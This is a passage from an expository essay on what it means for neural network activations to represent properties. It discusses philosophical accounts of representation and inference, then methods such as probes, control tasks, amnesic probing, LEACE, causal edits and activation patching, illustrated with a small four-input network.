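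Astobiza argues that Suárez's account cannot handle cases where the user of a representation is inside the system. He distinguishes imposed representations, such as maps, which people make for a purpose, from intrinsic representations, which arise within a system and guide its own downstream mechanisms. He thinks intrinsic representations often must match the structure of what they represent. His main examples include grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular lattice of places as an animal moves around. He cites recordings by Vollan and colleagues (2025) in which animals could no longer navigate accurately when the relations among groups of grid cells broke down, even though the downstream circuits were intact. He also objects that Suárez leaves representational force unexplained. If maps and equations get this force from the minds of their users, as Callender and Cohen argued in 2006, then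 an explanation of those minds can't appeal to users again.

The grid-cell evidence proves less than Astobiza wants, because Suárez grants that similarity can be the means by which a representation works. The experiments suggest that animals need the match to navigate, but that doesn't make the match part of what representing is. Suárez also explicitly set aside the question of how minds represent, as Astobiza acknowledges. Anyone who applies Suárez's conditions to activations will find the objection about representational force harder to answer. Pesonen points out that scientists can stipulate what their models represent, whereas theories of mental representation can't rely on stipulation. Nobody stipulates the content of learned activations either, so something else, such as selection during training, has to connect them to a target.

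### The charge of triviality

Scientists who want to learn about the world from a network face a separate problem. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval discusses generic networks, which scientists take off the shelf and apply to a problem with few assumptions about it. Inferences from such a network take only a bare form: the network outputs P, therefore C. A forecaster might see that the network predicts a hurricane will make landfall at New Orleans, and conclude that the hurricane will do so. Nobody interprets the parts of the network, so what Khalifa and colleagues call characterization is missing.

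This leaves two unattractive options. If surrogate inference requires characterization, many very successful scientific tools do not represent anything. If the bare form is enough, any inference from one thing to another is a surrogate inference, and the term becomes trivial.

Kieval's remedy is to look at the network's design, because scientists can use what they know about a problem to restrict what the network can learn. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, has layers that push its estimates of the distances between amino acids to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Distances on the surveyor's paper satisfy this rule automatically, since 10 cm must be less than 6 cm plus 8 cm, but a generic network can output three distances that no triangle could have. Kieval calls such restrictions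 indirect characterization. They give scientists some reason to expect that the learned states track real structure, even when nobody can tell which state tracks what.

Kieval thinks probes and interventions are the wrong way to supply the missing characterization, because they explain the network rather than the protein or the storm. This fairly describes most interpretability research, but the contrast seems overdrawn. If an experiment shows that a network predicts storms well because it uses a particular variable, meteorologists gain a testable hypothesis about storms. The remedy also makes representation a matter of degree, since even a standard design builds in some assumptions about the data.

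The charge does little to weaken the claim that a network represents something for its own downstream layers, because those layers can use a state that no scientist can interpret. Kieval himself describes the network as the user of its learned representations.

### Licensing an output and causing it

An internal state can license an output, because the output is correct if the state's content is true. Such a state resembles Ryle's "inference ticket", which entitles someone to infer one statement from another. A state that mediates an effect of the input is instead a step in the process that leads from the input to the output.

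Suppose the small network receives 1, 1, 0, 0 and answers "same". This answer follows from two premises, a = 0 (the first pair matches) and b = 0 (the second pair matches), together with the rule that two matching pairs stand in the same relation. The first premise is not enough by itself, because a is 0 on eight of the sixteen inputs and the correct answer is "same" for only four of those. The premises are in the activation, and the rule is in the weights, which serve as the network's inference ticket. The state a also mediates the input's effect on the answer. If x₂ changes from 1 to 0, a becomes 1 and the answer becomes "different".

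Licensing and mediating can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Licenses the answer | Does not license the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mediates an effect on the answer | a = 0 with b = 0, answer "same" | a = 1 with b = 1 in a miswired copy, answer "different" |
| Mediates no effect on the answer | h₁ − h₂ = 1 with b = 0, answer "different" | an added unit that copies x₁ and has no outgoing connections |

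In the miswired copy, the last two output weights are +0.99 instead of −0.99. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, both pairs differ, and both states represent this accurately. But the sum is 1.98, so the copy wrongly outputs "different".

A state in a large model can also cause an output without justifying it. Researchers found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is most active when the text or image concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that Anthropic, the model's developer, let people chat with a version in which this direction was artificially strong. When someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Even a conversation about the bridge would have given no reason to call it food. The experimenters had set the direction's strength themselves, so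 it did not mediate an effect of the question.

Someone reading the activation could use the difference h₁ − h₂ to justify an answer, although layer 2 never receives it and the network does not use it. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the difference equals 1, which means that x₁ is on and x₂ is off. The first pair therefore differs, and since the second pair matches, "different" is correct. The network reached the same answer from h₁ + h₂.

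The copy of x₁ does not license an answer, either alone or together with b. If x₁ is on, the two answers are equally likely to be correct, even for someone who also knows b. The copy would license an answer together with x₂ and b, but almost any fact licenses almost any answer given enough further premises. A claim about licensing therefore has to state which other premises it assumes.

An account of how a representation supports an inference has to state the task. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that base models, which have only learned to continue text, produce both valid and invalid conclusions as by-products of writing plausible sentences. If they are right, an internal state in such a model could support a conclusion as a likely continuation without supporting it as a true one. Subject–verb agreement largely avoids this problem, because in carefully edited text the likely verb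 form is usually also the grammatical one.

### Whether the network infers

The surveyor infers that the mill is 5 km from the church, but whether the small network infers that its pairs stand in the same relation depends on what counts as an inference.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers someone who recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. He restricts inference to conscious reasoning with beliefs and adds the "taking condition", which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This condition separates inference from cases in which one belief merely causes another. The layers of a network fail it, but this doesn't affect licensing, which depends only on the state's content and the task.

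Philosophers dispute the taking condition even as an account of human inference. If taking is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like one more premise, and the thinker must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described a regress of this kind in 1895. Wright (2012) would drop the condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Boghossian himself later observed that the conclusion about the wet streets comes so quickly that there seems to be no state of taking.

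Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offer a weaker account in *Inferential transitions* (2017). They stop the regress by treating the rule as built into the architecture of the mind, so it need not be another belief. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, quote Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions for a "bare" inferential transition. Both states must be discursive, which roughly means that they have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. The transition must follow a built-in rule that applies to the states because of their structure, and no other factor may be responsible for the transition. One such rule leads from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever X, F and G stand for. The rule can also be a bad one, since the account counts bad inferences as inferences.

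The small network has a rule built into its weights, but it fails the first condition because a and b are single numbers without sentence-like parts. The sums of roles and fillers that Zhang and McCoy fitted to language models come closer to meeting it, since the same filler can appear in different roles. Such structure still would not be enough, because a transition between structured states could be associative if their structure did not help cause it.

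Other accounts are more permissive about what counts as inference. Millière and Buckner explain that Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that work only for particular contents, such as a learned mapping from certain pixels to the label "dog", from procedures that work the same way whatever the content. Cameron Buckner sees no sharp line between association and inference. He gives the example of lions that have learned to attack giraffes, which are normally too dangerous, when the giraffes are stuck in a sandy riverbed. In his view, a lioness who judges that a new scene is relevantly similar to earlier ones is making an inference.

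Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. An association is a link that makes one thought bring up another, and it doesn't respond to reasons. For example, someone who vomited after eating poisoned fish may feel sick at the smell of that fish long after learning about the poison. Extinction, which means repeatedly encountering one item without the other, can weaken an association. So can counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the association, as a shock does when a dog tries to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a transition is probably associative if nothing else can directly alter it.

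They then consider how people alter language models. Suppose a model has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously". Further pre-training on ordinary text will remove this transition, a process that resembles extinction. Fine-tuning with low ratings for rude answers resembles counterconditioning. Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, doesn't target any particular transition.

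Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. On their view, telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas therefore doesn't give it a new belief, even though it looks like giving the model a reason.

This last step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. A judgment that Baltimore is not in Texas could be a pattern of activations that lasts only as long as the conversation. Boghossian's example also begins with a thought someone is having at that moment.

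If we allow such judgments, the rest of the argument faces serious problems. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that conversation is neither extinction nor counterconditioning, and that a model can learn from a prompt in ways that don't look much like association. For example, given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, it can complete 4 with 9. They could say that the prompt changes only the input, because the model was already disposed to produce 9 after those pairs. But before hearing that it rained, a person may likewise be disposed to conclude from such news that the streets are wet.

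*How LLMs Might Think* also infers too much from how people change a model. If training had produced the small network's weights, every change would have come from correcting errors, but the network would contain no simple association between a = 0 and "same", since a = 0 leads to "different" just as often. An associationist could posit four links, one from each combination of a and b to an answer. These links would give the same answers as a rule on all sixteen inputs, so we could not tell them apart by behavior on the task.

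The rule built into a network may not be the one its answers suggest. When a is set to 2 and b to 1, values that no input produces, a network that answered "different" whenever the two numbers differed would answer "different". The small network's sum is 1 − 2.97 = −1.97, so it answers "same". Its rule is closer to "answer 'different' when exactly one of the two numbers is zero".

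## Information that can be read out and information that is used

Researchers have to find an internal state before they can argue about what a network does with it. Nobody designed the activations of a large language model, so researchers often look for information in them with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that they train separately from the network to predict a property of the input from an activation. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. Researchers have disagreed for years about what that accuracy means, and many now combine probes with experiments that change the activations.

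### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether some layer of a language model carries the number of a sentence's subject.

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Run it on a few thousand sentences, labeled z = 1 if the subject is plural and z = 0 if it is singular, and record the activation h at one layer and one token of each sentence.
3. Train the probe on most of these activations.
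4. Count how often the probe is right about the sentences left out.

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation. It adds up the weighted coordinates and turns the sum into a probability that the subject is plural:

p = σ(w · h + c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to minimize the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for one sentence is −ln p if the subject is plural and −ln(1 − p) if it is singular. It is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. A probe that always outputs ½ has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

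The fourth step matters because probes overfit easily. Activations in the smaller version of BERT have 768 coordinates, and a linear probe of that size can fit any labels on 769 sentences, unless their activations happen to align. The sentences left out should also contain nouns that the probe wasn't trained on. Otherwise the probe may only have learned, word by word, that "key" is singular and "cabinets" is plural.

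On the small network with four inputs, a linear probe can tell from layer 1 whether the first pair matches. It only has to compare h₁ + h₂ with ½:

p(differ) = σ(10 × (h₁ + h₂ − ½))

This probe is right on all sixteen inputs, with a loss of about 0.007, and larger weights would reduce the loss further.

No linear probe can do the same from the raw inputs. Suppose that, with x₃ and x₄ held fixed and their contribution included in c, a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c were positive when the first pair differs and negative when it matches. The inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 would require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c would be positive. The inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 would require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, so the same sum would also have to be negative, which is impossible. The best linear rule gets twelve inputs right. Training on cross-entropy doesn't produce that rule, because the loss is lowest when all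 the weights are zero and the probe outputs ½ for every input.

The raw inputs do contain the information, though. A probe with a hidden layer could extract it, since the small network does so in the same way. So a probe's success or failure can depend on the kind of probe as much as on the activation.

### What the accuracy measures

The worry about success is that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "key" might always be a 7 and "cabinet" always a 2. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang then defined

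selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In one study, probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate as linear probes at identifying parts of speech, but much better at memorizing random labels. The accuracy of the hidden-layer probes was therefore weaker evidence about the model than that of the linear probes.

A control task for the small network can label each of the four values of (x₁, x₂) by coin toss. The first two units of layer 1 have the same values for 0, 0 as for 1, 1, so a linear probe can fit the labels perfectly only when these two inputs get the same label. Its best accuracy, averaged over all possible labelings, is 87.5%, so the selectivity for "first pair matches" is 12.5 percentage points. A probe that memorizes the raw inputs scores 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero.

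Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that if the aim is to measure how much information an activation carries, we should use the most accurate probe we can find, however complex. A weak probe just gives a worse estimate. But this leads to an awkward result. The activation h is computed from the input x and nothing else, so by the data-processing inequality

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x)

for any property Z. BERT's activations can't contain more information about the subject's number than the sentence itself does. Measured this way, the best place to look for grammar is the text.

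In the small network, the inputs carry 1 bit about x₁, layer 1 carries half a bit (it reveals x₁ only when the first pair differs), and layer 2 carries none. All three carry the full bit about whether the first pair matches. No layer gains information, but layer 1 makes that second bit easier to extract, so a linear probe can read it from layer 1 but not from the inputs.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) turned this ease of extraction into a number, the description length. Imagine that two people both have the activations and only one has the labels, which she must send to the other using as few bits as possible. She sends the first t labels at full price. After that, both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she pays only for what the probe fails to predict. With K possible labels and n examples, the total cost is

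L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ), summed over i from t + 1 to n

where p comes from a probe trained on earlier labels only. A property that is easy to extract has a short description, because the probe soon needs little help.

There are sixteen labels for "first pair matches" on the small network. Suppose the first four cover each value of the first pair once, with x₃ = x₄ = 0, and take 4 bits to encode. A linear probe trained on layer 1 then needs almost no bits for the other twelve, so the total is just over 4 bits. A linear probe on the raw inputs continues to give each label a probability of ½, so it needs one bit per label, or 16 in total. Description length is greater for a probe that needs more examples to reach the same accuracy, a difference that final accuracy doesn't show. It still depends on the family of probes, so it doesn't measure how much information is there for every possible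 reader.

The argument over the right probe has since given way to the more practical question of what to compare it with. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) gives the probe a control variable, such as the word's identity, alongside the activation and measures only what the activation adds. Another common comparison is a baseline that never sees the activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows why this baseline is needed. Sion used small artificial worlds described in text to test whether language models represent paths they do not choose. On 293 pairs of cases, a probe trained on the activations had a paired accuracy of 2.0%, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice had 19.5%.

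An exploratory follow-up had another flaw. A probe that can tell which candidate the model chose may be able to work out the unchosen target by elimination. Sion therefore built matched pairs of worlds in which the choice and the candidates' vectors stayed exactly the same while the correct unchosen path changed. Accuracy was 52.1%, and the difference from the 50% expected from guessing was not statistically significant. Sion does not conclude that the models lack representations of the unchosen target, because a failed probe is evidence only against representations that it could have detected with that amount of data.

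### Decodable but idle

A perfect score on a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. For example, the unit mentioned earlier, which we'll call h₅, copies x₁ and has no outgoing connections. Adding it to layer 1 of the small network raises the accuracy of a probe for x₁ from at most 75% to 100%. A probe can then recover x₂ as well, because x₂ = h₅ − h₁ + h₂. But all sixteen outputs would stay the same if we replaced h₅ with random noise.

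The idle unit also changes the scores for a property the network does use, even though the network works the same way as before. With h₅ available, a linear probe can distinguish all four values of the first pair and fit any labels we give them. Its accuracy on the control task rises to 100%, so the selectivity for "first pair matches" falls from 12.5 points to zero.

Trained networks also contain information that they don't use. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a certain property, such as the tense of the verb, could not help with the answer. Probes could still decode the property. Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which already reflected tense and number. In artificial tasks, probes could decode some properties well above chance even when those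 properties were random noise in the training data.

When a probe scores high on new examples, and well above suitable baselines, we can conclude that the activations carry information about the property, for inputs like these, in a form that this kind of probe can extract. The score doesn't show that the model learned the property for its task, that later layers use it, or that the output would change without it. Probes can sometimes recover the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong, which suggests that models don't use everything we can decode.

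One might still hope that decodability is a good sign of use, so that models whose activations reveal more grammar also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained several probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. One of these, the structural probe, learns a matrix B such that

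‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

For example, in "The key to the cabinets rusts", "key" should be one link away from "rusts", and "cabinets" should be two links away. The probe's score is the share of links it gets right.

To measure behavior, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in the models' overall pass rates, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The relationship was also not significant for a variant of the structural probe (p = 0.157) or for a probe that predicts which word each word depends on (p = 0.998). For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a parse tree to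 help, the slope of pass rate against probe score was slightly negative for all of these probes.

In the one apparent success, two of the probes predicted performance on pronouns such as "herself", which must agree with an earlier noun. But with so many probes and grammatical phenomena, an isolated correlation is weak evidence. A control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to recover similarities between words taken out of context predicted performance on irregular word forms, even though those similarities should be unrelated to grammar.

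They then looked at single links, such as the one from "key" to "rusts", in four of the harder sets. In three of these, for most models, the probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's on the pair only 40–60% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if the two were unrelated and the probe found the link about half the time.

This is good evidence against treating a parse-tree score as a measure of grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about what the models use. Thirty-two models is a small sample, and many do so well on BLiMP that there is little variation left to explain. Choosing a verb may also require much less information than a parse tree contains. The experiments that reversed subject number changed only that property, and the verbs changed to match. This is compatible with whole-tree scores failing to predict performance. Agarwal and colleagues did not change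 activations in this way.

Probe scores for different properties are also hard to compare. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. At the best layer for each, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker's identity is more prominent.

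Their "encoding probe" reverses the direction of prediction. It takes a list of features, such as the speaker, the speech sound and properties of the audio signal, and uses linear regression to reconstruct the activation. The measure is the share of the activation's variance that the features leave unexplained:

unexplained variance = 1 − R²

Refitting the regression without one group of features shows how much variance that group explains beyond the others. In the basic version of wav2vec2, removing the speech sounds reduced the explained variance more than removing the speaker did, the opposite of what the probe accuracies might suggest. In a version trained further to recognize speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with some success, but speech sounds accounted for almost none of the variance in those layers.

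The method also helps with correlated features. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may be detecting the word itself. Shen and colleagues found that syntactic features improved the reconstruction of BERT's activations even when word vectors were included, though the word vectors contributed more. The exact ranking is less certain, because a group of features can seem more important just because it contains more numbers.

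Even a property that explains much of a layer's variance may not be used. The original layer 1 of the small network, without the idle unit, has a total variance of ¾ over the sixteen input combinations. The two properties that the network uses, whether each pair differs, account for ¼, or a third of the total. The other two thirds come from which of its two inputs is on when a pair differs, and layer 2 never receives that information. Ranking the properties by variance would therefore put the ones the network doesn't use first.

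### Removing and reversing information

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use more directly. Remove a property from the activations, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see whether the output gets worse. To remove the property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Train a linear probe for the property, take its weight vector w, and delete the part of every activation that lies along it:

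h′ = h − [(h · w)/(w · w)] w

Researchers then train a new probe on what is left and delete its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe can do better than chance.

Deleting directions from a model's internal representations may hurt its performance regardless of what those directions represent. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrained its last layer to use it. If performance recovered, the loss of that property had probably caused the damage.

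They applied this to BERT, testing properties such as parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words. How accurately a probe could decode a property did not predict how much removing it hurt BERT's ability to fill in missing words. The intervention showed within a single model the same gap that Agarwal and colleagues later found across models.

One step of INLP is enough on the small network. The weights of the probe for "first pair differs" lie along (1, 1, 0, 0), and deleting that direction leaves h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/2 and h₂′ = (h₂ − h₁)/2. These always sum to 0, so the network's output is always what it would be if the first pair matched, and it is correct on only eight of the sixteen inputs. Deleting the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) instead replaces h₁ and h₂ with their average. This doesn't change their sum, so the output is still correct on all sixteen inputs.

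A random direction would be a poor control here, because in four dimensions, on average, a quarter of its squared length lies along the direction that matters. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the average share is 1/768. Random deletions are therefore a weak control in a large model, and may be too weak. They usually remove little of any direction the model relies on, so a larger effect from deleting a property's directions could mean only that the model relies on those directions for something.

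INLP may also delete more than it needs to. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) point out that it makes random changes to the activations, and they recommend methods for amnesic probing that delete less. One of these, mean projection, deletes only the direction that joins the average activation for one value of the property to the average for the other.

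LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It relies on a theorem. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. To make the averages equal, LEACE computes

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

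μ is the average activation over all inputs. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and P picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations correlate with the property. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it avoids training probes repeatedly.

On the small network, LEACE shifts h₁ and h₂ equally so that their sum becomes ½, the same edit that illustrated Harding's test for use. The network then treats the first pair as differing every time, so it gets right the eight inputs that it got wrong after INLP. Both edits remove the same linear information, but INLP replaces it with 0 and LEACE with the average, and the later layers respond to that value as they would to any other. Accuracy falls to 50% after either edit, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

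The guarantee also covers only the probe's loss, so a linear rule can still be more accurate than chance. After the LEACE edit, the rule "the first pair differs if h₁′ > ½" is right on twelve of the sixteen inputs. A nonlinear probe can still get all sixteen right from h₁ − h₂. Layer 2 doesn't use that difference, but the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and might well recover what a linear edit leaves behind.

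Researchers can also reverse a property instead of removing it, which is called a counterfactual edit. Hao and Linzen used one such method, AlterRep, to push BERT's activations to the opposite side of the directions for subject number. Other methods train a nonlinear probe and adjust the activation, within a fixed limit, until the probe's prediction changes to the other value. Activation patching serves a similar purpose by replacing the activation with one copied from a run on a different input.

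Reversing a value lets us make a more specific prediction than removing it. The small network gets all sixteen answers wrong if we replace h₁ + h₂ with 1 − (h₁ + h₂). Random damage might reduce accuracy to 50%, but is unlikely to make a model wrong nearly every time. One drawback is that the edit turns the activation (1, 0) into (½, −½), which no input can produce because units in this layer are never negative.

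### How reliable the edits are

An edit meant to remove a property can fail by leaving some of it in place or by damaging other properties. Damage to other properties is likely when they are correlated with the target property in the training text. In ordinary English, the noun just before a verb is usually its subject, so a probe for subject number may partly rely on the number of the nearest noun. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some information about both the subject's number and the nearest noun's number.

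Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits target the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and should leave alone the number of the noun before the gap ("keys"). They checked each edit with separate "validation" probes, trained on other sentences. For these probes, they selected sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one couldn't gain accuracy by detecting the other.

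P is the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and P* is what they should be. For a reversal, P* gives the new value probability 1, and for a removal, it gives singular and plural ½ each. The distance δ between P and P* is the total variation, which for a property with two values is the absolute difference between the probabilities they give to either value.

completeness of a reversal = 1 − δ(P, P*)

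completeness of a removal = 1 − 2δ(P, P*)

Selectivity has another meaning here than in Hewitt and Liang's work. It measures how little the edit changes the validation probe's probabilities for the other property, on a scale where 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

This gives a low score to an edit that does well on only completeness or only selectivity. For example, making no change is perfectly selective but incomplete.

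A 2024 version of the paper gives detailed results for the last layer of BERT. Each method has an adjustable strength, and these scores are from the setting where the method's reliability was highest.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
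| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM adjusts the activation using the gradient of a nonlinear probe, and RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions whose removal prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. With every method, increasing the strength changed more of the target property (greater completeness), but past some point it also changed more of the other property (lower selectivity).

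Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most edit strengths, as we would expect if BERT uses subject number and the edit flips it. More reliable edits generally changed BERT's choices more. However, these edits were made at the last layer, where the subject's number is hard to tell apart from the verb's.

The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. INLP and AlterRep used the same probes to find their directions, but their scores are far apart. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the idea of removing number, since "boy" can be made plural but no English noun lacks number. The validation probes had not been trained on activations without number, so their outputs on them may have been unpredictable.

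The small network shows how this could happen. A validation probe trained on layer 1 compares h₁ + h₂ with ½. After LEACE, the sum is exactly ½, so the probe outputs ½ and completeness is 1. After INLP, the sum is 0, so the probe predicts a match with high confidence and completeness is close to 0, even though the sum no longer carries any information. A low score can therefore mean either that the edit left the property in place or that it replaced the property with a constant that the probe classifies as one particular value. The low score may still be appropriate for predicting how the later layers behave, since they also treat a sum of 0 as a match.

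The best method seems to depend on the layer and the model. In the 2024 results, nonlinear reversals were more reliable than AlterRep in BERT's first nine layers and less reliable in the last three. The published version adds GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and concludes that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. This weighs against looking only for directions. But even a very reliable edit has been checked only against properties that had a trained validation probe, in this case the grammatical number of one other noun.

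In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) make the edit without a probe because they worry that the boundary a probe learns between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses. They instead move the activation in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to its score for "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the model's fixed vectors for the two words, d = γ(are) − γ(is). A step of length ε along it raises the gap between the scores by ε‖d‖, the most that any step of that length can. Choosing a direction only to raise the score for "are" would be riskier, because the score for "is" might rise even faster.

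They report higher reliability than earlier methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small Pythia model, using Canby and colleagues' measures. The method seems well suited to controlling what a model writes, but it is a poor test of what information the model uses. The edit is designed to change the verb, so when the verb changes, we learn little about whether the model relied on the subject's number. In the small network, an edit designed to turn "same" into "different" on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 could raise h₁ or h₃. Either change flips the answer, but only raising h₁ changes what the network represents about the first pair.

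## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a representation

If reversing a model's record of subject number changes the verb, the model uses that record. But this test doesn't measure how much of the subject's effect on the verb normally passes through the record. When "key" becomes "keys", the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". Some of this shift may pass through the record that researchers identified, and some through other parts of the network. Causal mediation analysis measures how much passes through each. It was first used to study people, and researchers have applied it to language models since about 2020.

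### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl (2001) considers a drug that gives patients a headache. Some of them take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may also affect the disease the drug is meant to treat. If it does, aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes.

Let x be the original condition (no drug) and x′ the changed one (drug). M(x) is the value that the mediator takes under x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when the condition is x and the mediator is set to m. Pearl's definitions are:

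total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if we withheld the drug but gave each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on the drug.

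To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl combines one condition with the mediator value that would occur under the other. It would be simpler to give everyone the same aspirin dose m and compare Y(x′, m) with Y(x, m), but this measures what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. It can't isolate the indirect effect because no dose of aspirin turns off the drug's direct effect.

In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. If Y = αx + βm and m = γx, then raising x by 1 has a direct effect of α, an indirect effect of βγ and a total effect of α + βγ. When the condition and the mediator interact, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing. Then the total effect is a full recovery, but the direct effect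 (of the drug without aspirin) and the indirect effect (of aspirin without the drug) are both zero.

The direct and indirect effects can also add up to something larger in size than the total effect. In the small network with four inputs, let Y be 1 for the answer "same" and 0 for "different". Changing the input from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 1 makes both pairs go from matching to differing. The answer is "same" both times, so the total effect is 0. Suppose the mediator is the first two units of layer 1, whose sum is a. Setting them to their new values while keeping the old input gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the answer becomes "different" and the indirect effect is −1. Changing the input while holding the two units at their old values gives a = 0 and b = 1, so the direct effect is also −1.

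We can always make the parts add up by measuring one of them from the other end. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this decomposition to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who in 1992 defined the direct effect that Pearl later renamed "natural". They paired it with a "total indirect effect", which changes the mediator after the condition has already changed:

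total indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x))

For Pearl's patient this is 1, because adding aspirin produces the whole effect in someone who already has the drug. The total effect is then 0 + 1 = 1. We can't tell from the data whether to attribute the effect to the drug or the aspirin, since it occurs only when the patient has both.

### Activation patching

The natural effects are hard to measure in people. Each patient would have to take the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug, and we can't learn how much aspirin a patient takes in each case unless we test that patient under both conditions. Pearl proves that we can sometimes estimate the average effects anyway, but only under assumptions about what else influences the mediator and the outcome.

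A network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem. We can run it on as many versions of an input as we like, record every activation, and set any activation to any value. Measuring an indirect effect takes three runs, a procedure called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the original input, such as "The key next to the cabinets", and record the output. This is often called the clean run.
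2. Run it on a contrast input, such as "The keys next to the cabinets", and save the activation chosen as the mediator.
3. Run it on the original input again, but overwrite the mediator with the saved activation and let the later layers compute as usual.

The difference between the outputs of the third and first runs is the natural indirect effect. Researchers have to choose the mediator, the contrast input and the output measure, and each choice can change the result.

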